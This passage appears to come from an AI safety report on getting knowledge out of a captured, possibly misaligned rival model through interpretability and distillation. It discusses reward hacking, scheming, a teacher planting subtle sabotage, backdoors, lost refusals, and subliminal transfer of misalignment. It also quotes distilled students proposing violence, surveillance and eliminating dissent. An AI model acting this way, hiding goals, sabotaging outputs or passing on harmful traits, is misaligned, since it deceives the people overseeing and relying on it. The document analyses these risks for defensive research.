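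All four players improved, but the experiment had no control group, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. After seeing a dozen AlphaZero solutions, a strong player may just learn to distrust natural-looking moves, whatever concept the solutions illustrate. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level are less prone to it because they already look for unobvious ideas. To rule it out, other grandmasters would have to study AlphaZero's moves in random positions and then take the same final test. The researchers made this comparison only with the networks.

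With so few puzzles, chance differences in their difficulty could also matter. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and the researchers call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, the rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts the gain less than three standard errors from zero. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

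Scoring people by their agreement with AlphaZero does little harm in chess, where the program is far stronger than any person, but it would be a serious weakness for the holder of a captured model. A chemist who learns to predict which routes the model picks will also learn to pick any that serve the rival, so the holder would have to score its chemists on whether their routes work.

The players also learned concepts that nobody could quite put into words. The researchers describe one loosely as improving one's pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, and admit that what its examples have in common may not be clear. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first put the bishop two squares further on, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later,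 White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, but only because of that pawn move. Another puzzle involved a quiet queen move and an unconventional pawn sacrifice. The grandmaster who studied the concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

AlphaZero's search program supplied pairs of preferred and rejected lines of play, but most models have no source of such pairs. A more general tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the model's activations. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the autoencoder re-describes the activations using a larger number of features, few of which are active at once.

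Suppose a layer has 4,000 activations. The autoencoder might have 32,000 features, and it handles each input in three steps:

1. It computes a score for every feature from the 4,000 activations.
2. It keeps the largest scores, perhaps 50 of them, and sets the rest to zero.
3. It rebuilds the 4,000 activations by adding up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its score.

In symbols, with *x* for the original activations and *x̂* for the rebuilt ones,

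*f* = keep largest (*Wx* + *b*), *x̂* = *Df* + *c*

and training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to make *x̂* as close to *x* as possible. Because only a few features can take part each time, it pays for each one to stand for something that recurs in the data. Nobody specifies what the features should mean. A person, or a language model, looks afterwards at the inputs that activate a feature and those that don't, and proposes a label.

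The result is only a partial account of the network. The autoencoder loses part of the original activations when it rebuilds them, and the lost part may matter. A feature never gets a label if none of the holder's inputs activate it. According to *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which tested the method on images and in an ecology case study, earlier work achieved only partial "unmixing" of overlapping features. The autoencoder is attractive because it can find concepts nobody thought to look for. When researchers already know what they are looking for, a probe usually does better, according to *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts protein structure.

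Sparse autoencoders may also find a model's concepts without finding the rules that connect them. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applied the method to Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells. The features were well organised biologically but contained little about how genes regulate one another, which a biologist would need to know to predict the effect of switching a gene off. The method may have missed this information, or the models may never have learned much of it.

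### An Alzheimer's hypothesis from Pleiades

Pleiades is a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Prima Mente. It was trained on fragments of human DNA, including the short pieces that dying cells release into the blood, and on their methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that affects which genes are active. Prima Mente used the model to build a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample. Prima Mente and Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, worked out what the classifier relies on and described how they did it in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026.

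The researchers first trained probes on the model's last layer, which predicted a DNA fragment's methylation and length accurately but its position in the genome less well. The probes showed what information was available to the classifier, but not what it used. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and estimated how much a small change in each feature would alter the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's.

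The features also illustrate a limit of the method. An autoencoder finds straight directions, but when the team plotted the activations in three dimensions, fragment length followed a U-shaped curve. The features represented length with varying specificity, so no single feature represented length as a whole. The curve bent most sharply at certain lengths, including 147 and 167 base pairs. About 147 base pairs of DNA wrap around each of the protein spools that package it, and including the stretch that links one spool to the next brings the total to about 167.

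The team no longer needed the model after this point. They chose seven simple measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of fragments shorter than the spool length, and calculated each for 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features. They then resampled their training group of 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, 100 times and kept the 11 features that were selected in at least 90 of the samples. They used these in a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the 11 numbers into a probability, as a linear probe does with activations.

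They tested the regression on 25 people from a separate study and scored it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Like the measure *K* for hidden knowledge, AUROC is a share of pairs. Each pair has one person with the disease and one without, and it counts if the regression scores the person with the disease higher. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.

| Features in the regression | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
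|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals are wide because the sample has only 25 people. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's, there would be 156 pairs of one person with the disease and one without, and moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUROC by 0.08. Fragment length did better than guessing, but its interval overlaps the others too much to establish that it beats methylation.

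Goodfire also tested the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51. The company takes this to mean that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that failed on new data for any other reason would get the same score.

The study acknowledges its main weakness, which is that interpretability can identify what drives a model's predictions but not whether this reflects the disease or an accident of data collection. Settling that takes laboratory work and larger groups of patients, and the companies had begun testing larger groups when they published.

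### Does the hypothesis hold up?

Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire presents the work as a customer story in *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire predicts that extracting insights from superhuman models will become one of the main ways of doing science, though it concedes that success is not guaranteed. No outside group seems to have published a replication, and a full one would be hard because Prima Mente trained Pleiades on a proprietary dataset (*Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*). The trade magazine GEN reports that Prima Mente is using Pleiades in a clinical study at 15 sites in the UK, which may produce better evidence but will not be independent.

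*Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on DNA in blood, describes an exploratory study in which Alzheimer's patients had less DNA than healthy older people at two characteristic fragment lengths, about 166 and 500 base pairs. This makes it more plausible that fragment length carries a signal of the disease. It also makes the idea less new than the title of the Goodfire study suggests, though that study's systematic use of many genomic regions may still be original.

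*Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* (Macías, Alba-Linares and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 patients with 35 healthy people and found no significant difference in median DNA fragment length (167 and 165 base pairs). But a median over all the DNA in a sample could hide differences in particular regions, which the 11 features measure.

This could well be an accident of data collection. According to Liu and colleagues, the type of collection tube and the delay before processing can both change the distribution of fragment lengths. In one study of healthy people, the share of short fragments also rose significantly within 30 minutes of eating. If a clinic had drawn its patients' blood at a different time of day from its volunteers', a model could have learned to detect who had eaten recently.

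A holder who found this hypothesis in a captured model would be in the same position as a researcher with a promising idea and a small pilot study. The holder could collect new samples, standardise the handling and measure the fragments without running the model again.

### A narrow channel

This independence from the model is the main reason to think that hidden goals are unlikely to be carried over with the extracted knowledge. Pleiades contributed roughly the idea of looking at fragment lengths, especially those below certain thresholds. The patients' data determined which 11 features to keep and how much weight each should get. Even if the model had picked the features itself, a choice of 11 out of 2,478 contains only about 99 bits of information, as much as a dozen characters of plain text. The model's weights would fill about 14 billion bytes at a common level of precision. A disposition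 to deceive, or a plan that depends on circumstances, could not fit in 99 bits.

The regression cannot contain a hidden backdoor either, because a person can read all 11 weights and see how changing any measurement would change the result. A weight large enough to let one measurement override the rest would be obvious.

A narrow channel does not protect the holder from bad or selective advice. A rival could train a model so that its most prominent features lead to false hypotheses, and the holder would waste time and money testing them. False hypotheses should fail a fair test, but the test data must not share the flaws in the model's training data. If the same clinic supplied both datasets, a handling error could make a false hypothesis look true in each. True hypotheses can also serve the rival's interests if the model leaves out others, such as synthesis routes that don't need the rival's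 materials. Testing the hypotheses one by one would not reveal the omission.

Large autoencoders have far too many features for people to label, so researchers often use a language model to label them. If the holder used the captured model for this, they would be relying on its descriptions of its own features, which would give it more influence over their conclusions. A trusted model should label the features, and the holder should test the labels. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* describes a suitable procedure that turns each proposed label into a testable prediction.

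The protection is weaker in the AlphaZero case because the grandmasters received no readable statement of the concepts. They learned from examples of the program's play, much as a student network would, and people who learn this way can absorb habits that nobody meant to teach. Each grandmaster studied only 12 to 16 positions, and a separate chess engine could have checked every one. In a field with no such engine, the holder would do better to insist on a concept that somebody can write down.

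### What it costs

Reading out concepts is slow. The AlphaZero method discards about 98% of its candidates, and 13 of the rest took up the time of four of the world's best chess players. The Pleiades study has 15 authors and produced one hypothesis, which may be wrong. It also needed blood samples from people whose diagnosis was known to fit and test the regression. A captured model may contain thousands of useful ideas, and a holder who extracts them one at a time will get through only a small fraction before they lose their value.

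Automatic labelling reduces the work, but according to the Boltz-1 study, thoroughly evaluating every feature is still too expensive for some research groups. Someone also has to recognise which features are new. In some of the clearest successes, researchers recovered things that people already knew. Goodfire, for example, found that a species' place on the tree of life can be read from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. The company also cites work showing that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by a form of rotation. The tree is a good test of the method because biologists could check it against their own, but the holder of a captured model gains nothing by extracting a tree it already has.

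Some concepts may be beyond people. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts, such as control of the centre, from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. A more modest explanation is that the deeper layers drop information once the network has used it to choose a move. The accuracy figures don't show whether concepts that people cannot understand replace the familiar ones.

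The AlphaZero study can't settle the matter, because its method kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples, and these were tested only on top chess players. Schut and colleagues suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word, and that other learners may need a different kind of teaching. Both suggestions assume that the knowledge comes in pieces small enough to name. Much of a model's skill at designing a synthesis or writing a program may instead consist of many slight adjustments, none of which would mean much to a chemist or programmer on its own.

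## Training a trusted model on the captured model's outputs

A skill made up of many slight adjustments is hard to extract piece by piece, but a student model can learn it by distillation from the captured model without anyone having to name or understand it. Once the student is good enough, the holder can lock the captured model away and use the student instead.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, set out this plan in Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (2025). Greenblatt had in mind a developer that suspects its own model of being misaligned, but the holder of a captured model faces nearly the same problem. The student must start as a trusted model, one the holder has reason to think has no hostile goals. The hope is that it will learn the captured model's skills without adopting its aims.

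### Student, prompts and channel

Greenblatt suggests starting from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, because today's base models are probably not coherently misaligned. In the simplest case, a developer distils what a model learned through reinforcement learning back into the base model it was trained from. The holder of a captured model may not have the rival's base model, and even if it does, the rival trained that model too. The holder will normally have to use its own base model, which was trained on different data and may split text into different tokens. Starting from a randomly initialised model would raise the fewest doubts, but that model would have to learn everything, including language, from the captured model.

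The prompts determine which skills the teacher shows. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026), puts a typical dataset at around a million prompts and says finding good ones is now often the hardest part. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, got better results with prompts from the teacher's later training. Even copying the standard wording around each problem helped. These prompts also made the student's outputs less varied, so the researchers recommend mixing in others. A holder could look for prompts from the teacher's training with the technique that made OLMo 2 write out examples resembling its training data.

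The channel is the kind of output the student learns from. Sequence distillation uses text the teacher writes. Logit distillation uses the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities, which anyone with the weights can read. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities are used to score it. The holder could also copy the teacher's internals, for example by training the student to reproduce the teacher's activations. Greenblatt leaves this out because it would lose many of the safety benefits.

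### The three losses

Training changes the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss. In the formulas below, *T*(*v*) and *S*(*v*) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to token *v* at position *t*, given the prompt and the text so far.

In sequence distillation the teacher writes the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, and the loss is

−Σₜ log *S*(*y*ₜ)

It is large when the student gave a low probability to what the teacher wrote.

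Logit distillation compares the two sets of probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when they are identical. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, give the standard form:

τ² Σₜ Σᵥ *T*(*v*; τ) log [*T*(*v*; τ) ÷ *S*(*v*; τ)]

Here τ is the temperature. The network's last layer gives each token *v* a raw score *z*ᵥ, called a logit, and the token's probability at temperature τ is exp(*z*ᵥ/τ) ÷ Σᵤ exp(*z*ᵤ/τ). A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, so unlikely tokens count for more. It also makes the training steps smaller, and the factor τ² offsets this.

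In on-policy distillation the student writes an attempt, the teacher reads it, and the loss, averaged over many attempts, is

Σₜ Σᵥ *S*(*v*) log [*S*(*v*) ÷ *T*(*v*)]

The student's probabilities are now the weights, so researchers call this reverse KL and the previous version forward KL. A variant that takes less computation calculates log *S* − log *T* only for the token the student chose, which gives the same value on average. Li and colleagues found that this single-token variant worked about as well as using the most likely tokens. The developers of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, used the whole vocabulary because they considered single-token estimates noisy and unstable, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

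Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from an AI company that offers tools for this kind of training, compares learning from a teacher's text to watching a chess grandmaster play excellent moves in positions a beginner rarely reaches. On-policy distillation is more like having a coach grade each of the beginner's own moves. Another advantage for the holder of a captured model is that the model writes no text and only returns probabilities for text the trusted student wrote.

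To see what the full probabilities add, suppose the teacher's text has reached "wash the product with" and only three tokens can come next. The last two columns show how strongly one training step, at a temperature of 1, pushes the student's score for each token up or down.

| Token | Teacher | Student | Push if the teacher writes "water" | Push from the full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
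| water | 0.70 | 0.40 | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| brine | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| acetone | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.35 |

In sequence distillation, the student will most likely see "water", which gives a loss of −log 0.40, or 0.92. The training step then lowers the probabilities of both "brine" and "acetone", which is a mistake for "brine" because the teacher rates it higher than the student does. With the teacher's full probabilities, the loss is 0.34, and the step raises "brine" slightly and lowers "acetone", which changes the most. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities become 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14, which gives the two less likely tokens more influence.

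If the teacher completed this exact sentence thousands of times, the average push from its samples would match the last column. But long texts almost never repeat, so the student gets only one sample per position and needs many similar passages to learn what it could learn from the teacher's probabilities at a single position.

### Skill recovered and its cost

The "Qwen3 Technical Report" gives the clearest comparison of compute, and Thinking Machines Lab reproduces its figures. The Qwen team first trained a small student model on a teacher's outputs, then tried two ways of improving it further. The scores are from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students.

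| Training | Score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the teacher's outputs | 55.0% | not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave a better result with a tenth of the compute. In Thinking Machines Lab's own version of the experiment, sequence distillation on 400,000 prompts brought an 8-billion-parameter student to 60%. On-policy distillation then raised that student to 70% with another 77,000 prompts. The company estimates that sequence distillation would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%.

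The savings were even larger when the company trained a base model on mathematics with reinforcement learning and then distilled the result back into the original base model. The student matched its teacher in under 10 training steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and needed 50 to 100 times less computation. The company argues that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for strategies that work, while a student only has to learn the strategy that the search found.

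Thinking Machines Lab considers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, very difficult to distil. Greenblatt expects distillation to save some computation here, but is unsure whether distilling from GPT-4.5 could produce an equally good base model with a fifth of the original computation. The holder of a captured model should therefore expect to save the most computation on what the rival taught it by reinforcement learning, provided the holder's own student model is already comparably well pretrained.

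Most of these results also come from closely related models. Many developers now train a separate expert model for each field and merge them by on-policy distillation, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that the teachers are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model. A captured model will rarely be this closely related to the trusted model.

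Li and colleagues found that how much a student learns depends heavily on how well the teacher matches it. One 1.5-billion-parameter student closed more than 80% of the gap to a teacher that was a further-trained version of itself. The same student gained nothing from a slightly better 7-billion-parameter teacher, which had been trained on the same data and had little new to teach it. In another test, two teachers of similar ability produced different results, and the more effective one shared more of its likely next tokens with the student from the start. Training the student on 200,000 answers written by the less effective teacher before the on-policy stage improved the final result.

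A holder with an unfamiliar teacher should probably do the same, starting with sequence distillation. It may not need to keep generating new student attempts throughout the second stage. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that doing so is often unnecessary and can do harm when teacher and student are poorly matched.

Some practitioners think distillation contributes less than its reputation suggests. Lambert argues that it mostly starts new behaviour, which then needs a great deal of reinforcement learning, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also treats distilled data as a starting point for later training. Both discuss companies that get another company's outputs through a paid service, which usually hides the model's reasoning and most of its probabilities. Whoever holds the weights can see both,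 so they should get better results from distillation, but they still can't assume that the strongest model is the best teacher.

**Different vocabularies.** Sequence distillation works between any two models because it passes on only text. The other channels compare probabilities token by token, which is awkward if the models split text into different tokens. In *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) assign each teacher token's probability to the longest student token that the teacher token begins with. If the teacher gives 0.6 to "palladium" and 0.1 to "palladous", and the student's longest match for both is "pallad", then "pallad" gets 0.7.

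With three teachers, this method closed between 34% and 44% of the gap between teacher and student on mathematics and programming tests. For one pair of models, however, the student's pass rate on code fell from 49% to 9% because the student was learning how the teacher's vocabulary divides up whitespace. Leaving out positions that contained only spaces or tabs prevented this drop.

A student model can benefit just as much from a teacher with a different vocabulary. In *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026), students gained 5.6 points on average from a teacher with a different vocabulary and 5.5 from one with the same vocabulary. The gains can vary by task, though. In *SimpleOPD* (2026), a Gemma model that learned from a Qwen-family teacher improved from 25.5 to 34.2 on a proof-writing test but fell from 68.8 to 67.5 on a final-answer test.

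The choice of loss strongly affects whether a student learns the teacher's knowledge or only its skills. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) used tables of random digits to stand for facts. Some teachers learned extra tables, and others learned a new way of combining results. On-policy distillation with reverse KL passed on the skill, with 79% accuracy on problems of a kind the student had not seen, but accuracy on the new facts was only 13%. Switching to forward KL raised accuracy on the facts from 11% to 54% in one model and from 33% to 94% in another.

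This is because reverse KL moves each token's score in proportion to the probability the student already gives it. Suppose the teacher gives the right catalyst a probability of 0.98, the student gives it 0.001, and each model splits the rest equally between two wrong catalysts. Forward KL then pushes up the right catalyst's score about 90 times as strongly as reverse KL does.

Tang and Yang found the same pattern with real material. Their teacher model scored 85% on a set of facts from 2026, but the student's score went from 11% to 10%. In mathematics, where the teacher scored 44%, another student improved from 17% to 24%, closing about a quarter of the gap.

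Forward KL also has limits. He et al. found that distilling into an already well-trained student improved its reasoning but slowed its learning of facts compared with ordinary training on text. By that stage, the teacher also had low confidence on most of the facts the student still lacked. Using the teacher's probabilities only where its confidence was high, and the original text elsewhere, kept about 97% of the factual recall and raised reasoning scores by 61–71%. The holder has no original text for the rival's private facts, so it would do better to extract them by questioning the captured model, check them, and write its own training text from the answers.

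### Long tasks transfer badly

Agent tasks are the hardest to distil, because an early mistake changes everything that follows. In on-policy distillation, the teacher then has to score situations it would never have reached itself. *TCOD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. As training went on, the smallest student models moved further from their 30-billion-parameter teacher, and their success rate fell to nearly zero.

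*Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (2026) found that the teacher's scores are reliable up to the student's first error and less reliable after it. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports that longer training doesn't fix this problem. The problem also appears in long solutions that involve no tools. Li and colleagues had a teacher take over unfinished solutions from a student. The teacher was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points more accurate when it took over after 16,000.

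The strongest recent results come from training students to imitate a teacher model's whole runs. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the teacher. Luna solves 88% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The study ran Luna 4,000 times on other problems and trained students on the 2,970 successful runs. On SWE-bench Verified, a student with 32 billion parameters improved from 6% to 35%, and one with 4 billion improved from 3% to 28%. On AppWorld, where a model operates everyday applications for a user, the larger student improved from 12% to 59% and the smaller from 7% to 48%. The teacher scored 89%.

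These students were trained on the teacher's actions and short summaries of its reasoning, because OpenAI hides the full reasoning. The holder of a captured model could use the full reasoning, but may gain nothing by it. When Kopiczko and colleagues repeated the experiment with an open teacher, training on summaries worked at least as well as training on the full reasoning in every setting.

Collecting this data meant letting the teacher act thousands of times, which is running the captured model as an agent, even in a sealed simulation. A holder could instead let the trusted student act and use the captured model only to score it, but this breaks down on long tasks. *TCOD* partly fixes the problem by starting with short stretches of a task and gradually lengthening them, which improved success by up to 18 points over plain on-policy distillation. The student takes every action in one version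 of the method, but a holder would have to rule out the other version because the teacher first carries the task almost to the end.

The captured model could also act as an adviser. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model consulted another model during training and later worked alone. The student reached about 60% success when the advice was used to score its own attempts, 4.4 percentage points more than when it was trained to imitate the advice. With this method, the captured model would only answer questions, but the student would act on the answers, so bad advice could still do damage if the student had real tools.

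### Why misalignment might stay behind

Greenblatt's argument depends on the holder of a captured model having more freedom to choose training data than the original developer had. To produce a capable model, a developer has to train on whatever data and tasks work best, even if they also teach the model bad habits. Once the model exists, generating examples of its skills takes few resources, and the holder can choose which ones to train a student model on.

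The main example is reward hacking, or earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing what the task was meant to teach. Suppose the rival's reinforcement learning involved a lot of reward hacking, and this led the model to scheme against its users. The rival could not simply have thrown out every attempt that contained a hack, because many of those attempts also taught the model something useful. A filter would also have been unreliable, because reinforcement learning rewards the hacks it misses.

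The captured model already has the skills, and nothing trains it to get past the holder's filter. The holder can pick prompts on which the model rarely reward-hacks, delete the hacks it finds, and train the student on the rest. If reward hacking caused the scheming, the student may never start to scheme. A holder who distils a chemistry model can likewise delete every route that needs the rival's materials, even without knowing why the model favours those routes.

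Greenblatt also hopes, more speculatively, that a student trained to imitate a schemer may not become one. It might instead behave like an agent drawn at random from the many that fit the examples. Some of these would have worse strategies than the original, which would make them easier to catch. But the student might equally learn to predict the teacher so well that it reproduces even the teacher's rare bad behaviour.

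Distillation takes fairly little compute, so the holder can try again with different examples if the first student is bad. This only helps if the holder can tell a bad student from a good one. Greenblatt rates such techniques as "mildly to moderately promising" and expects their effectiveness to be hard to judge.

### Three ways it can fail

Some harmful examples may be too subtle to catch, such as a program with a well-hidden weakness or a research plan with a flaw that wastes months. Greenblatt proposes a hierarchy of checks, from a quick look by a cheap AI to human judgment on the hardest cases. But the holder wants the captured model because it contains knowledge the holder lacks, so the most valuable outputs are often the hardest to check. The rival may also have trained the model to plant subtly harmful examples in case anyone distilled it.

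The student itself might help identify the sabotage. At first it is too weak to understand the sabotage, but it has to understand it to some extent before it can imitate it. Greenblatt suggests questioning the student about the examples during training, hoping to catch it after it understands them but before it becomes misaligned enough to lie. Training on the most suspicious examples last should make that period easier to find.

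Misalignment could also transfer to the trusted model when every training example is harmless. The outputs contain a lot of information about the network that produced them, and the trusted model may learn to reproduce them by developing much the same internal structure, including the same goals. Li and colleagues saw student models take on a teacher's habits even when this made them worse. When they distilled a model's earlier version into a version improved by reinforcement learning, the improved model lost almost all its gains. Distilling from a larger teacher in the same family, which scored slightly higher than the student, lowered the student to the same level. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that unsafe behaviour transferred between agents despite filtering.

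The amount of information involved makes it hard to rule out that the student also picks up other traits from the teacher. In the Alzheimer's study, choosing 11 measurements took at most about 99 bits from Pleiades. A million worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each contain five billion tokens, and logit distillation adds a probability for every vocabulary entry at each position. Giving the student more information per example lets it learn skills from fewer examples, but also gives it more information about the teacher's other traits.

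Finally, the student may become a schemer for reasons unrelated to the examples. If training tends to turn any sufficiently capable AI into a schemer, the student will become one once it is capable enough, whatever the holder filters out. Greenblatt considers this case close to hopeless. The same problem would affect an equally capable model that the holder trained from scratch, so it is more a reason to avoid having such a model than an objection to distillation.

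### Safety training gets lost

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a student trained on such a model's outputs often learns its skills without learning to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but little, if any, of the original model's safety training. The brief gives no measurements to support this.

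*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On some prompts, the first sentence of the model's reasoning determined whether it would refuse, and first sentences with similar meanings led to opposite results. In an OpenAI model studied for comparison, the refusal developed gradually during the reasoning. The study suggests that distillation may be partly responsible for the difference, because a student model can learn the form of careful reasoning without its function. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that a safety gap between teacher and student remained even when the student was trained on the teacher's safety reasoning.

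A student model can lose its teacher's refusals without any effect on its benchmark score. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) lists other behaviors that can be lost this way, including well-calibrated confidence, abstaining when appropriate, and recovering from errors. It cites work on distilled code models whose performance under adversarial attack dropped by up to 285% more than their teachers' did. A holder who tests only whether the student can design a synthesis may not notice that it no longer indicates when an answer is a guess.

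The student can also lose good behaviour it had before. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on internal company documents, and its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. When the lab mixed ordinary conversations into the training data, the score fell only to 79%. The lab then used the original model as a teacher for on-policy distillation, which brought the score back to 83% without any loss of the new knowledge. This remedy suits a holder well because the teacher is an earlier version of the trusted student. However, it has only been shown to restore instruction-following, and it may not remove a goal that the student picked up from the captured model.

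The loss of refusals is weak evidence that such goals will also be lost. A model refuses dangerous requests, and someone distilling chemistry or programming will probably include few of those. Backdoors may not transfer through text for a similar reason, and *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that students inherited little of their teachers' backdoor behaviour that way. But a preference for the rival's materials could influence every route the captured model writes, so it might appear in thousands of the student's training examples.

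## Whether the teacher's general dispositions pass to the student

Subliminal learning could pass on a captured model's preference for the rival's materials even if the holder deleted every route that used them. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described the effect in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In their best-known example, a model came to favour owls after training on lists of numbers generated by another model that favoured owls.

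### Owls from lists of numbers

Researchers first give a teacher model a known trait, either by fine-tuning it or by putting an instruction such as "You love owls" at the start of every input. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers and discard any reply that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a student, which starts as the same model without the assigned trait, on the remaining replies. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the control, a second student trained the same way on numbers from a model with no assigned trait. Finally, they ask both students questions that never mention the trait.

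Cloud and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to Swissinfo's *Los modelos de IA pasan "subliminalmente" rasgos no deseados*, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control. Students also became much more likely to name their teachers' other favourites in a test of ten animals and trees.

The team found the effect by accident while studying misalignment, as Anna Sztyber-Betley, one of the researchers, explained in Dziennik.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja ma własne upodobania*. They had trained a model to write faulty code, and it began to behave like an internet troll in general, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Asked for random numbers, it gave ones like 666 and 420. They removed the numbers with obvious bad associations and fine-tuned a new model on the rest, and the new model became a troll too. Its answers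 encouraged crime and violence, according to Hughes (2026) in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, whose headline quotes one of them. Cloud and colleagues also found transfer through computer code and written reasoning, which are much closer than random numbers are to what a holder would use for distillation.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, measured how misalignment grows with the amount of training data. They instructed the teacher to be evil and had it write only numbers, then asked each student 300 questions. Language model judges rated 2.0% of the control's answers unsafe. For students of the evil teacher, the rate was 10.7% after 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000. Human judges who did not know which student had written an answer gave slightly higher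 rates, up to 38.0%. One student, when asked about ruling the world, proposed surveillance and eliminating dissent.

The students' readiness to refuse plainly harmful requests hardly changed, so a test that measured only refusals would have missed the shift.

More data also made the transfer more precise. With few examples, a teacher that favoured tigers might produce a student that favoured lions. As the training sets grew from 1,000 to 40,000 examples, the number of animals that gained more than every alternative rose from 2 of 16 to 14 of 16. The number of distinct examples mattered even when the total amount of training stayed the same. A holder planning to distil a million worked solutions therefore can't learn much from a pilot student trained on a few thousand.

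### When the base models differ

Cloud and colleagues found that traits pass mainly between models derived from the same base. An apparent exception was transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) explain in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that these two models began training from the same weights, although their later training differed.

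Using the holder's own base model as the student should therefore make transfer weaker, but it doesn't rule it out. Dong and colleagues trained students from one model family on numbers written by a teacher from another. Preferences for animals and plants transferred more weakly and less consistently than within a family, but still increased with the amount of data. The effect was clearer when they told a Qwen teacher to identify as Qwen, Claude, GPT, Llama or Mistral, and trained Gemma students on its numbers. For each identity, 100,000 examples or fewer were enough for the student to rank it first. Ordinary text can also carry a simple preference between families. Prasanna and colleagues found that a liking for an animal passed from Qwen to Llama through chat answers and mathematical solutions.

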